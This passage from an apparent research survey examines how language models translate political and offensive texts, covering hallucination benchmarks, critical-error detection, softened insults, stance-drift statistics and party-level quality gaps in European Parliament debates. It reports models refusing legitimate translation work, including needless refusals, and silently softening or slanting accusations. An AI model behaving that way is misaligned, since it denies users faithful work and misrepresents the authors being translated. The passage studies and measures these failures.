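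Supplying the text seems to help most when a model avoids a subject only in its own answers. R1 is the clearest case. It gave censored replies to nearly every sensitive question but didn't visibly refuse to translate articles on the same subjects. Supplying the text helps less when the wording resembles what safety training teaches a model to avoid, such as sexual violence, hatred of a nationality or heavy swearing. It doesn't help when a separate filter blocks the text before the model can process the instruction.

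Political texts can fall into any of these groups. A model will probably translate an essay on Taiwan's status or a speech about taxes without objecting. But testimony about wartime rape, or a speech that calls a neighbouring people vermin, contains the same kind of material as the Swiss rulings and the hateful posts. None of these studies compared refusals for texts from opposing parties or countries, so they can't show whether models refuse texts from one side more often.

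## Tests for omissions, additions and softened wording in translation

A model that agrees to translate a political speech may still drop an accusation, invent a detail or replace an insult with something milder. Translation researchers have several tests for serious changes of meaning, but they developed them for other kinds of text. The tests are good at detecting invented facts and output in the wrong language, but much worse at detecting softened wording.

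### Wrong languages and invented facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the test set HalloMTBench in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* because leading models no longer made errors on older tests of hallucination (output that is unfaithful to the source). They had four models translate about 4 million English texts, each into one of 11 languages. Three LLM judges checked the 16 million translations, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two judges had flagged. This left 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.

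In some translations, the model left the text in English or wrote in the wrong language. In others, it repeated words over and over or added content that was not in the source. For example, an English speaker mentions getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation adds that they bought it on the shopping site Tmall.

HalloMTBench has no category for missing content, so a translation that left out a whole accusation could pass as faithful. Its judges check additions only for invented facts, so they are unlikely to flag a translation that softened "lies" to "mistakes". *HalOmi* (2023) labels omissions in 18 translation directions, but its translations come from NLLB-200, an older Meta system that omitted content so rarely that examples were hard to find.

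Wu and colleagues then gave the same English texts to 17 models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated in 33.2% of its translations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.5%, GPT-4o in 33.6%, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, in 84.0%. These rates are high because every text had already caused at least one of the four original models to fail. Only about one in 3,000 of the original translations had a confirmed error. The rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones, so a full speech is probably riskier than a paragraph.

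The type of error matters more to an editor than the overall rate. Among the original translations, 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations were in the wrong language, which most readers would notice. For Qwen3-Max, 69% were invented additions, which someone who can't read the source would probably miss.

The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of the additions and on nearly all the other errors. But the same three judges had picked out those cases, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed. *HAT*, by Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, provides a much larger dataset for developing detectors, with labels on the exact words at fault in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs.

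### What counts as a critical error

WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation software, defines serious errors more broadly. WMT's *Shared Task* (2021) asked researchers to detect critical errors in translations of English Wikipedia comments. Critical errors mislead readers in ways that could affect matters such as safety, reputation or legal position. In *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia told the translators who labelled the data to look for changes in toxicity, safety information, names, sentiment or negation, and numbers.

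Toxicity here means hate, violence or profanity. Keeping it in a translation is not an error if the source contains it, but removing it is as serious an error as adding it. For example, dropping the half of an angry comment that contains the swear word is a critical error.

The guide is more lenient about mild weakening. Translating "strongly recommend" as "recommend" isn't a critical error, and neither is dropping "a lot" from "I still like you a lot". That is reasonable for Wikipedia comments but not for diplomacy, where a minister may deliberate over whether to condemn an attack or strongly condemn it. The softened French sentence from the first section, in which criminals became amateurs and lies became mistakes, would probably pass too, because it still criticises the government and has no altered name, number or swear word.

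Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested how well language models detect critical errors in translations from English into German. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of errors the detector flags, $FN$ the number of errors it misses, $TN$ the number of sound translations it passes, and $FP$ the number of sound translations it flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

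| Test set | GPT-4o, short instruction | GPT-4o, detailed instruction | GPT-4o-mini, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2022 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

A score of 0.33 is poor. Judging from GPT-4o's other published scores on the 2021 set, about 29 of every 100 translations had a critical error. GPT-4o found roughly 20 of them but also flagged about 23 of the 71 sound translations. The poor score was partly due to the short instruction, which covered any major error. The detailed instruction, which listed Specia's five categories, raised the score slightly.

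SynCED is much easier, probably because many of its errors are artificial and people checked the labels. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025), a study of detectors that can run on a user's own device, gives hallucinations, mismatched names and reversed negations as examples of critical errors. Such errors change the content of a claim, while softening may change only its strength. A detector that scores 0.95 on SynCED could therefore miss a lot of softening. The scores can't show how much, because the test sets don't label softening separately.

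### Rules written for a single text

Judging a translation is easier with instructions on what to look for. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, most of them short texts. Each contributor submitted a text, a correct translation and one or more pass/fail rules. An example qualified only if the contributor's translation passed and at most two of up to ten translation models did. A second contributor who knew the languages then reviewed it. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse, which is wrong under the example's rule because the nurses are men.

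The next table covers 911 of the hardest text examples. Google's Gemma 4 checked each translation against the rules and, separately, gave it an overall score out of 100 without seeing the rules. The last column shows scores from a version of COMET that doesn't need a reference translation.

| Translator | Passed every rule (%) | Overall score from Gemma 4 | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
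| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7 | 83.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 77.5 | 66.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.8 | 69.8 |

COMET ranks the five in the reverse order. The human pass rate is high by design, since the contributors wrote both the translations and the rules. For a fairer comparison, 22 people fluent in the languages gave translations of 317 examples scores out of 100. Before seeing the rules, they gave the contributors' translations an average of 81 and Gemini's 77. Afterwards, the averages were 91 and 68. Even fluent readers seem to overlook some errors, or think them minor, until somebody points them out.

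A rule for the French politician's sentence might be "The translation must accuse the government of crimes. A word for incompetence or poor judgement fails." The faithful version, "This criminal government", passes, and so would "this gang of crooks". "This government of amateurs" fails, although it had the highest BLEU score of the five outputs. The rule describes the softening, so the judge doesn't have to notice it unaided. But "Their government of criminals" also passes, and it accuses another country's leaders. Catching that error would take a second rule about whose government the speaker means.

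Rules like this could also help compare languages, because the French accusation is the same whether it is translated into English or Korean. Zouhar and colleagues tried to reuse 100 of their examples with five new target languages. On average, only 31% passed the automatic and human checks for a given language, but examples that were difficult because the source was hard to understand passed more often than those whose difficulty depended on the target language.

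The drawback is that people have to write the rules. A contributor who sympathises with one party could easily write stricter rules for its speeches, especially since contributors to this benchmark see the models' translations first. It would be safer for the same people to write the rules for both sides before seeing any translations.

Testing how models translate political texts would also require a new collection. The benchmark's list of difficulties has no political category, and the closest label, which appears 138 times, is for differences in the strength of words. Reviewers also filtered out explicit or otherwise problematic submissions, which are among the texts a model is most likely to soften.

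The models have the skill to avoid most of these failures. When Zouhar and colleagues showed them the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. But a newsroom can't write rules for every sentence, and when the models were asked to write their own, the rate rose to only 13.0%.

### Toxicity added and toxicity removed

Softening often removes toxicity from the source text, but most research has looked for toxicity that translation systems add. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced NLLB-200, accepts that a system should translate toxic text faithfully but concentrates on preventing additions. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) covers translations of more than 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages and reports added toxicity in 0% to 5% of the translations, depending on the language. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues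 then built a filter that removed roughly 25% to 95% of added toxicity (*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, 2023).

A newer test, in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), compares toxicity before and after translation. A classifier gives the source a score $z_s$ and the translation a score $z_t$. Because the classifier rates some languages as more toxic than others, the researchers subtract the average scores for harmless sentences in each language, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$. The added toxicity is then

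$$\Delta = (z_t - \mu_t) - (z_s - \mu_s)$$

They flagged a translation if $\Delta$ was above a threshold and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. In 207 languages, they flagged less than 1.5% of the translations from each of four systems.

The test can't support *Omnilingual MT*'s conclusion that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, because its source sentences are all harmless and the systems had nothing to remove. It would also miss removals in abusive texts, because it flags only increases. If a hateful post scores 4 above the average for its language and the translation scores only 1 above, $\Delta$ is −3 and the test doesn't flag it. Researchers could measure removal by using abusive texts and flagging large decreases. They would still need another method for political accusations, since a classifier might not rate "criminals"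 or "lies" as toxic.

A drop in toxicity also doesn't show why the model changed the text. In examples from *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024), a GPT translation missed a Chinese abbreviation for gay men, and another GPT translation turned a Tamil threat to beat someone with a slipper into gibberish. The model probably didn't understand the Tamil, so it would be wrong to count this error as softening.

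### Keeping insults intact in Singlish

Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, tried to preserve toxicity when translating Singlish posts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Volunteers chose or wrote the best translations of 20 sentences, some harmful and some harmless, and the researchers put these in the prompt as examples. To measure how much of the original each model retained, they converted the post and its translation into lists of numbers, $e_s$ and $e_t$, and calculated their similarity:

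$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_s \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_s \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

They also translated the output back into Singlish and compared it with the original post. GPT-4o mini did best overall, so they used it to translate 200 more posts, and people rated those translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The table shows the similarities multiplied by 100.

| Target language | Similarity to the original | Similarity after translating back | Human rating of GPT-4o mini | Human rating of the volunteers' choices |
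|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 69.5 | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 72.8 | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 29.5 | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Tamil has the highest similarity score after translating back but by far the lowest human rating. Raters said the Tamil translations often softened insults or replaced them with polite forms. GPT-4o mini may have restored some of the slang when translating back, or the similarity score may depend more on subject than on tone. Tamil's low direct similarity isn't good evidence of softening either, because the volunteers' choices scored only 30.8. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they tended to give low marks, but they still preferred the volunteers' choices to the model's output.

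Ge and colleagues did not measure toxicity itself, and their human rating combines meaning and tone in one number. The volunteers' choices may also be too mild, because Ge and colleagues say the volunteers, who worked for public-sector organisations, applied stricter moral limits when they wrote their own translations.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to keep the insults. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech in Urdu, uses a translation prompt that asks for the same tone and intensity and tells the model not to "soften or sanitise". This could lead to more refusals, since one of the models Nishimwe and colleagues tested refused more often when its instructions included keeping swear words.

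### Whose words change

Detecting softened wording, even perfectly, doesn't show whether a model favours one side. Suppose three models each translate 100 accusations by government politicians and 100 by opposition politicians, and each model changes the force of 20 of them.

| Model | Government, softened | Government, strengthened | Opposition, softened | Opposition, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
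| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Models A, B and C all have an error rate of 10%. Model A's errors look random, model B softens both sides' wording equally, and model C makes the government sound fiercer and the opposition milder. Only model C is slanted, but model B would still be a poor choice for a newsroom.

None of these tests could distinguish the three models. In WMT's 2021 task, a detector only has to decide whether a translation contains a critical error, not name its category. HalloMTBench records the language pair, the model and the type of error, but not who was speaking. To find a slant, evaluators would have to record the speaker's side and the direction of every change. They would also need a statistical test to rule out chance, like those used in some studies of stance.

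## Whether an author's stance survives translation

Shafiabadi and Yvon test whether translation shifts an author's stance. An evaluator labels the stance of each source text and its translation, then checks whether the labels have moved more toward one side than the other. None of the twelve multilingual models they evaluated reliably preserved stance in every translation direction tested (French into Arabic and Arabic into French would be separate directions).

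### Counting the texts that change sides

In a hypothetical example, a model translates 200 opinion pieces about a proposed law, 110 for it and 90 against it.

| | Translation supports the law | Translation opposes the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the law | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Source opposes the law | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

McNemar's test, which also works for one-sided refusals, ignores the 158 texts that kept their stance and compares the two groups that changed:

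$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 12)^2}{30 + 12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7$$

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value this large would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the texts' shift towards opposition.

Now suppose that 21 texts move each way. The statistic is zero and the totals are the same before and after translation, but the model has reversed the position of 42 authors out of 200. An editor who quotes one of those translations will misrepresent its author, even though the errors cancel out in the totals. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of texts that changed (21% in both cases) and the net drift (9 percentage points towards opposition in the first case and none in this one).

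McNemar's test allows only two labels, but many political texts are neutral. An evaluator can ask two yes-or-no questions about each text, whether it supports the law and whether it opposes it, or use the Stuart–Maxwell test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more labels. Leaving out the neutral category would be a mistake, because a translation can turn an attack on the law into a neutral report without turning it into support.

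### What the pairing adds

Shafiabadi and Yvon also adapt the two-proportion Z-test, which in its usual form compares the share of supportive texts before and after translation. If those shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their average is $\bar{p}$ and there are $n$ texts, then

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}} = \frac{0.55 - 0.46}{0.05} \approx 1.8$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the evaluator would report no shift. The two tests give different results because the Z-test treats the sources and translations as unrelated sets. It allows for the possibility that the first set happened to include more supporters, which can't be true when both sets contain the same 200 articles.

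Ignoring the pairing often makes a test too cautious. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* shows this with simulations of matched patients. The simulations had no real effect, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. A chi-squared test for independent samples, which is equivalent to the Z-test, gave one less than 4% of the time in 14 of 20 scenarios, while the rate for McNemar's test never fell below 4%.

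The Z-test is the right tool for comparing separate groups, such as the supportive and opposing articles. In the example, 27% of the supportive texts and 13% of the opposing ones changed sides, a significant difference (z = 2.4). Comparing these rates also avoids a problem with McNemar's test, which can suggest slant when the collection is merely unbalanced. If 150 of the articles support the law and 50 oppose it, and a model reverses 20% of each group at random, 30 texts move towards opposition and 10 towards support. McNemar's statistic is then 10, which looks like strong evidence of slant even though the model treated both sides alike. Starting with equal numbers on each side prevents this problem.

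### Planted distortions and twelve failures

To check that their tests work, Shafiabadi and Yvon deliberately distorted translations to different degrees, and the tests responded to the degree of distortion. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If the only changes are reversals in one direction, McNemar's statistic equals the number of reversals, so planting 3, 6 or 12 of them gives a statistic of 3, 6 or 12. The usual threshold is 3.84. (For so few changes, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which is less cautious than the exact test and raises fewer false alarms than the chi-squared approximation.)

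Planted distortions show that a test can catch a real shift, but not how often it reports a shift in a faithful translation. That rate matters for interpreting the main result because a model counts as unreliable if it fails in just one direction. If an evaluator tested 20 directions separately at the 5% level, even a flawless model would fail at least one 64% of the time. Twelve flawless models would be very unlikely to all fail if their failures were independent. But the failures probably aren't independent if every model translates the same texts and the same tool labels the results, since a tool that misjudges one language could make all twelve fail in that language.

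A statistically significant shift can also be small. If translation changed the stance of 10% of 5,000 texts, a net drift of one percentage point would be significant. A drift towards opposition also differs from the gaps in translation quality between parties that Lerner and Yvon report, because it affects whichever side supports the measure in question.

### One classifier, two languages

Studies of thousands of texts normally use a classifier to label stance in both languages. If the classifier tends to score Arabic texts as more hostile than equivalent French ones, a perfect translation from French into Arabic will appear to shift towards opposition.

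A classifier can make stance appear to shift in translation even if its error rate is the same for both sides. Suppose it labels every source text correctly but mislabels 10% of the translations on each side. With 150 supportive and 50 opposing articles, it will label 15 supportive translations as opposed and 5 opposing ones as supportive. McNemar's statistic is then 5, which indicates a statistically significant shift even though every translation preserved the author's stance.

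Models label the stance of some posts differently after translation. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection*, Vasilakes, Scarton and Zhao (2025) used Google Translate to translate 1,778 English posts from an existing collection of X posts into six languages, then had four models label the stance of every version. Nearly half the posts had a political target such as Trump, Ukraine or Taiwan, and most of the others were about company mergers. For three of the models, the pattern of errors differed significantly from the English one in five of the six languages. For the most accurate model, Ovis 1.6, it differed significantly only in Hindi and Chinese.

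The experiment can't show whether translation changed the stance of some posts or the models classified the same stance differently across languages. But all four models received the same translations, and their consistency across languages varied widely. Kappa was at least 0.7 between every pair of languages for Ovis and below 0.3 for every pair for Llama-Vision, so much of the instability must come from the classifiers. These are small models from 2024, and even Ovis had an F1 of only 0.61 in English.

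A stronger judge also does worse in a less common language. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether social media posts described a source of stress. Its accuracy was 90.3% on the English posts and 82.3% on Swahili translations. On the simpler question of whether a post was about COVID-19, its accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 92.4%. No native speaker had checked the translations, so translation errors may account for part of the drop.

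Accuracy can also rise after translation. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) reports that sentiment classifiers were right about 65% of the time on tweets in their original languages and 70% on English versions from Google Translate. Translation is unlikely to have added information about the writers' feelings, so the English classifier was probably just better than the others. In *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (2026), a stance detector was 74.6% accurate on Korean news articles but less accurate on their translations into English, Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic. The study suggests that the translations may have lost implicit cues, though the detector may also have been weaker in those languages.

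An evaluator can check for this problem by running the same classifier on professional translations of the same texts. If they show the same shift, the model may not be the only cause. Professional translations aren't a perfectly neutral baseline, however. According to *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, both human and machine translations drift towards the mix of positive and negative words that is usual in the target language. Only machine translation also narrowed the range of meaning, especially for words about knowledge and certainty, which distinguish what a minister knows from what she merely claims.

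Human readers could replace the classifier. *Transitude* (Al Sharou and Moorkens, 2024) proposes showing machine translations of 30 opinion posts to Arabic-speaking refugees and asylum seekers in Ireland and examining the opinions they form. This would measure how a translation affects its audience, which is what an editor cares about, but using readers is too slow and expensive for comparing twelve models in many translation directions.

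### Evidence that the message gets through

Comparing texts in a single language also avoids the classifier problem. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, machine-translated TED talks and news stories into a second language and back, then ran the same sentiment classifier on the original and the result. They also machine-translated existing human translations back into the original language and compared them with the original. The study covered English, German, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese and used three translation systems that predate the use of chatbots for translation.

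Most of the comparisons showed a statistically significant shift, which is unsurprising because some language pairs had around 400,000 lines of text. But the shifts in the talks mostly did not match those in the news stories, and Hartung and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent bias. The shifts in the talks were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distributions of sentiment scores usually differed by less than 0.02. The difference was closer to 0.08 for Chinese text, but the Chinese classifier was trained mainly on reviews of products such as phones, cameras and cars, and it had no neutral label.

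This result is compatible with Shafiabadi and Yvon's, because sentiment and stance differ. "I am furious that they repealed this law" is negative in sentiment but supports the law. A translation could preserve that sentiment while reversing the stance. Back-translation may also have hidden some faults, as it can with translated prompts.

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) found that moral content largely survived translation from English into Polish. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts that people had already labelled for appeals to five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Skórski then trained one set of classifiers on the English posts and another on the translations, and compared how well they recovered the labels. Their AUROC (the probability that a classifier scores a random post with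 the label above a random post without it) typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

These posts were a hard test because they included hate speech and arguments about Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and American elections. The instructions helped by telling the model to keep slang, vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression, and by suggesting Polish swear words. Claude checked roughly 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts and found no fault in 94.6%. Another 3.9% had minor faults such as a softened tone, and 1.5% had errors, including reversed meanings and needless refusals. Claude belongs to the same model family as the translator, so the true rates of faults and errors could be higher.

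The classifier comparison is also a weaker test than it looks, because the Polish classifiers learned from the translations and could adapt to any consistent softening. If Claude had turned every "criminals" into "amateurs", a classifier trained on the result would have learned that "amateurs" marks a moral complaint. The small gap shows that posts about fairness still look different from posts about loyalty, but it is little evidence that the complaints are as strong as before or aimed at the same people. Two opponents in an argument may also both appeal to fairness, so detecting that appeal doesn't show which side an author is on.

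Separate evidence suggests that translation can soften an author's tone. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared the politeness of texts by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with that of texts translated from English. The native speakers' texts were sometimes very polite or very rude, but the translations rarely were. The English originals may have been less extreme too, so the comparison doesn't prove that translation softened them. It does suggest that a translation could keep an author's position but tone down their rudeness, a change that a label of "for" or "against" wouldn't capture.

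### Messages that models write and then read

*Stance Drift*, published in October 2026, measures how well a position survives when one person uses a model to write a message and another uses a model to read it. A model receives a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax" and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and writes an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no memory of the task, then reads the argument and picks the stance it expresses. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. Random guessing would pick the right stance 20% of the time.

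None of the nine models recovered more than 70%. The table shows five of them and groups the published error patterns into three kinds.

| Model | Exact stance recovered (%) | Right side, wrong strength (%) | Moved to or from neutral (%) | Opposite side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 20.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3 | 33.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
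| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 26.8 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.8 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 18.0 |

Most errors changed the strength of the author's stance, not its direction. With only three labels (for, neutral and against), GPT-5.4 would have scored about 92% instead of 59%. Nearly all of its strength errors made a mild position sound stronger. Strong agreement survived 99.6% of the time, but mild agreement survived only 15% of the time and mild disagreement 14%. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work from an outsider's point of view and giving it more room to reason raised its overall score to 77.5%.

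Nine people read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on the proposition that "the use of AI should be abandoned", to test whether the writing or the reading was at fault. Most of the readers thought that each of the 20 arguments meant to express mild agreement actually disagreed, so the writing was at fault there. The arguments for mild disagreement seemed mild to the human readers, but GPT-5.4 consistently labelled them as strong. A single unusual proposition is weak evidence, and AI models may have particular trouble arguing for their own abandonment.

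The writing half of this experiment has little bearing on translation. The model had only a proposition and a word or two of instruction and had to invent the rest, whereas a translator has the author's whole argument. A model that can't write a mildly worded case for abolishing AI may still translate one well.

The reading half is more relevant, because a judge does the same task when it labels a translation's stance. Across the 100 arguments, GPT-5.4's individual labels matched the majority view of the human readers only 47% of the time. A typical reader matched it 74% of the time, though that reader's own vote counted toward the majority. Suppose a politician strongly opposes a law and a model's translation makes the opposition mild. A judge that reads mild disagreement as strong would label both texts as strong opposition and miss the change.

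## Whether models handle some parties' texts worse than others

A translation can preserve an author's stance and still be clumsy, incomplete or wrong in places. If this happens more often to one party's speeches than to another's, readers who depend on translations get a poorer account of that party. Lerner and Yvon looked for such a difference in European Parliament debates.

### One sentence in 21 languages

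Their dataset, 21-EuroParl, contains 72,234 sentences from 2009 to 2011, each in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party, country and committee. They matched the English version of each speech with the other 20 versions. They kept a sentence only if it corresponded to exactly one sentence in every language and an automatic score rated each pair as close in meaning. This removed about 76% of the material, probably including many idioms and insults that human translators had rendered loosely, which may be especially hard for a model.

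The test uses the 23,386 sentences from 2011. Translating each sentence from each of the 21 languages into the other 20 gives 420 language pairs and 9.8 million translations per model. Lerner and Yvon tested five models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. All are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

Each prompt contained one sentence and the names of the two languages, but not the speaker's name or party. Any difference between parties must therefore come from what their members said, how they said it, or the human translations used for scoring.

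In most cases the model was translating a human translation, not the politician's own words. A speech delivered in Portuguese, for example, has human translations in the other 20 languages. Of the 420 language pairs for that speech, 20 start from the original, 20 end in it, and 380 have a human translation on both sides. Only about 5% of these translations start from the original, as a newsroom normally would.

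### From scores to ranks

Lerner and Yvon scored every translation with BLEU and COMET and averaged the scores for each of the Parliament's eight party groupings. Combining the results from 420 language pairs was harder because BLEU scores depend heavily on the target language. From English, Llama 3.1 70B scored 50.1 into Spanish and 19.0 into Estonian, but the size of that gap doesn't show how much better its Spanish was. Estonian packs more grammar into each word, so a small difference in phrasing can lose more matches. COMET scores aren't comparable between language pairs either.

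A simple average would also give some languages much more influence than others. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best and worst groups were 3.7 BLEU points apart in translations into German but only 0.9 apart in translations into Romanian, so German would count about four times as much as Romanian in any comparison of the parties.

The researchers replaced the scores with ranks, using a voting method called the Borda count. In each language pair, a group gets one point for every other group that scored lower, so the best gets 7 points and the worst gets 0. If $r_{g,\ell}$ is the rank of group $g$ in language pair $\ell$, with 1 as the best, its final score is

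$$B_g = \frac{1}{420}\sum_{\ell=1}^{420} (8 - r_{g,\ell})$$

If a model treated all the groups alike, their ranks would vary at random and each group would average about 3.5.

The table applies the method to Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English, averaged over the 20 source languages. The last two columns give the average points over all 420 pairs. (The paper's text attributes the English scores to Qwen3 8B, but the caption names Llama 3.1 70B. The caption must be right, because the appendix gives Qwen3 8B scores of 34.7 to 36.6 for the same translations.)

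| Group | Politics | BLEU into English | Points | Average points, BLEU | Average points, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | Centre-left | 41.59 | 7 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| EFD | Eurosceptic right | 41.54 | 6 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| EPP | Centre-right | 41.31 | 5 | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| ALDE | Liberal | 41.12 | 4 | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| ECR | Conservative | 40.07 | 3 | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| EFA | Green and regionalist | 39.90 | 2 | 3.81 | 1.06 |
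| Non-attached | No group, many far right | 39.78 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| NGL | Far left | 39.76 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.34 |

The ranks don't show how large the differences are. S&D scores 0.05 BLEU points higher than EFD, and ALDE scores 1.05 higher than ECR, yet each lead counts as one Borda point. The highest-ranked party, with 7 Borda points, scores only 1.83 BLEU points higher than the lowest, with 0.

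Llama 3.1 70B's published translation scores average 25.5 for S&D and 24.1 for the far-left NGL across all 21 target languages. The source language and the choice of model make a much larger difference. In translations into English, the same model scored 33.2 from Lithuanian and 48.7 from Spanish. Also into English, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1 for its best group, S&D, while the larger model scored 39.8 for its worst, NGL, so switching to the larger model would improve translations of NGL speakers more than closing the smaller model's gap between groups.

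### Large groups ahead, with exceptions

S&D, EPP and ALDE, the three largest groups, took the top three places for every model on both measures. NGL, on the far left, always did badly, and its average never exceeded 1.41 points. The non-attached members also did badly. Since the centre-left and centre-right both did well, scores did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. This differs from the broadly progressive slant that several studies found in models' own writing.

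Lerner and Yvon describe the result as favouring the majority parties over outsiders. That description fits the scores for NGL and the non-attached members, but EFD, also a small group of outsiders, usually scored close to 3.5. With Qwen3 4B, EFD averaged 4.49 points on COMET, almost the same as ALDE.

The Greens' result depends on the measure. On BLEU, their group averaged between 3.4 and 3.8 points, about what equal treatment would give. On COMET, it averaged between 1.1 and 1.6, and it ranked below the non-attached for three of the five models. The study doesn't show which measure is closer to readers' judgments, so it would be premature to say that models translate the Greens' texts badly.

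The pattern is consistent across models. The Borda scores of the two Llama models correlate at 0.98, and those of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B at 0.96 or higher, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to be the cause. This consistency is weaker evidence that the models are unfair, because every model received the same sentences. If NGL's members used more difficult sentences, all five models would do worse on them in most of the 420 pairs.

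### Harder sentences or unequal treatment

To separate the effects of party and topic, Lerner and Yvon used the committee listed for each speaker and ran a two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effect of each factor while controlling for the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, party still had a significant effect in 288 of the 420 pairs on BLEU and 411 on COMET. Topic had a significant effect in 331 pairs on BLEU and 417 on COMET.

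Committee is a crude measure of topic, however. In the researchers' example from the dataset, a member whose listed committee deals with transport is speaking about press freedom. The effect of party also varied significantly with the committee in most pairs, so a group could do relatively well on farming and badly on foreign affairs, which a single party ranking would hide.

Another possible cause is the language a member originally spoke in. People's own speech tends to be less regular than translated text, so it may be harder for a model to match. This could explain some of the widest gaps. NGL did worst by a clear margin in translations into Portuguese, and both of Portugal's far-left parties belonged to NGL. Non-attached members did worst by a clear margin in translations into German, and they included Austria's Freedom Party. In both cases, many of the reference texts were probably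 the members' own words.

This doesn't explain the overall ranking, which hardly changed when the researchers left out every translation into the language of the original speech. In a separate analysis that controlled for the original language, party still had a significant effect for Llama 3.1 70B in 287 pairs on BLEU and 411 on COMET.

These significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat each sentence as an independent observation, although many come from the same speech or speaker. A small group may have only a few frequent speakers, and one member with a difficult style could lower its average. A test that compared speakers rather than sentences would be more convincing.

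The reference translations are also a problem, because human translators may have rendered a fiery speech more freely than a procedural one. A model that translated the fiery speech accurately but more literally would then get a low BLEU score. COMET should penalise it less, but it relies on the same reference. Lerner and Yvon used no human ratings because the test was so large, and they say smaller studies with human judges should confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

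Even a real difference in quality would not show that the models changed the politicians' arguments. In the invented French example from the first section, the softened accusation got a higher BLEU score than the faithful version. A group's translations could therefore score well even if its attacks were toned down, or score badly because they were awkward, even if they preserved every accusation. Averages also combine all kinds of failure, so they don't show whether a model refused a sentence, added a comment or chose the wrong verb.

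### How predictable each party's texts are

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, looked for the cause in how well models predict each party's texts. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same probabilities can show how surprising an existing text is to the model. If the model gives a text of $L$ tokens the overall probability $P(t)$, its perplexity is

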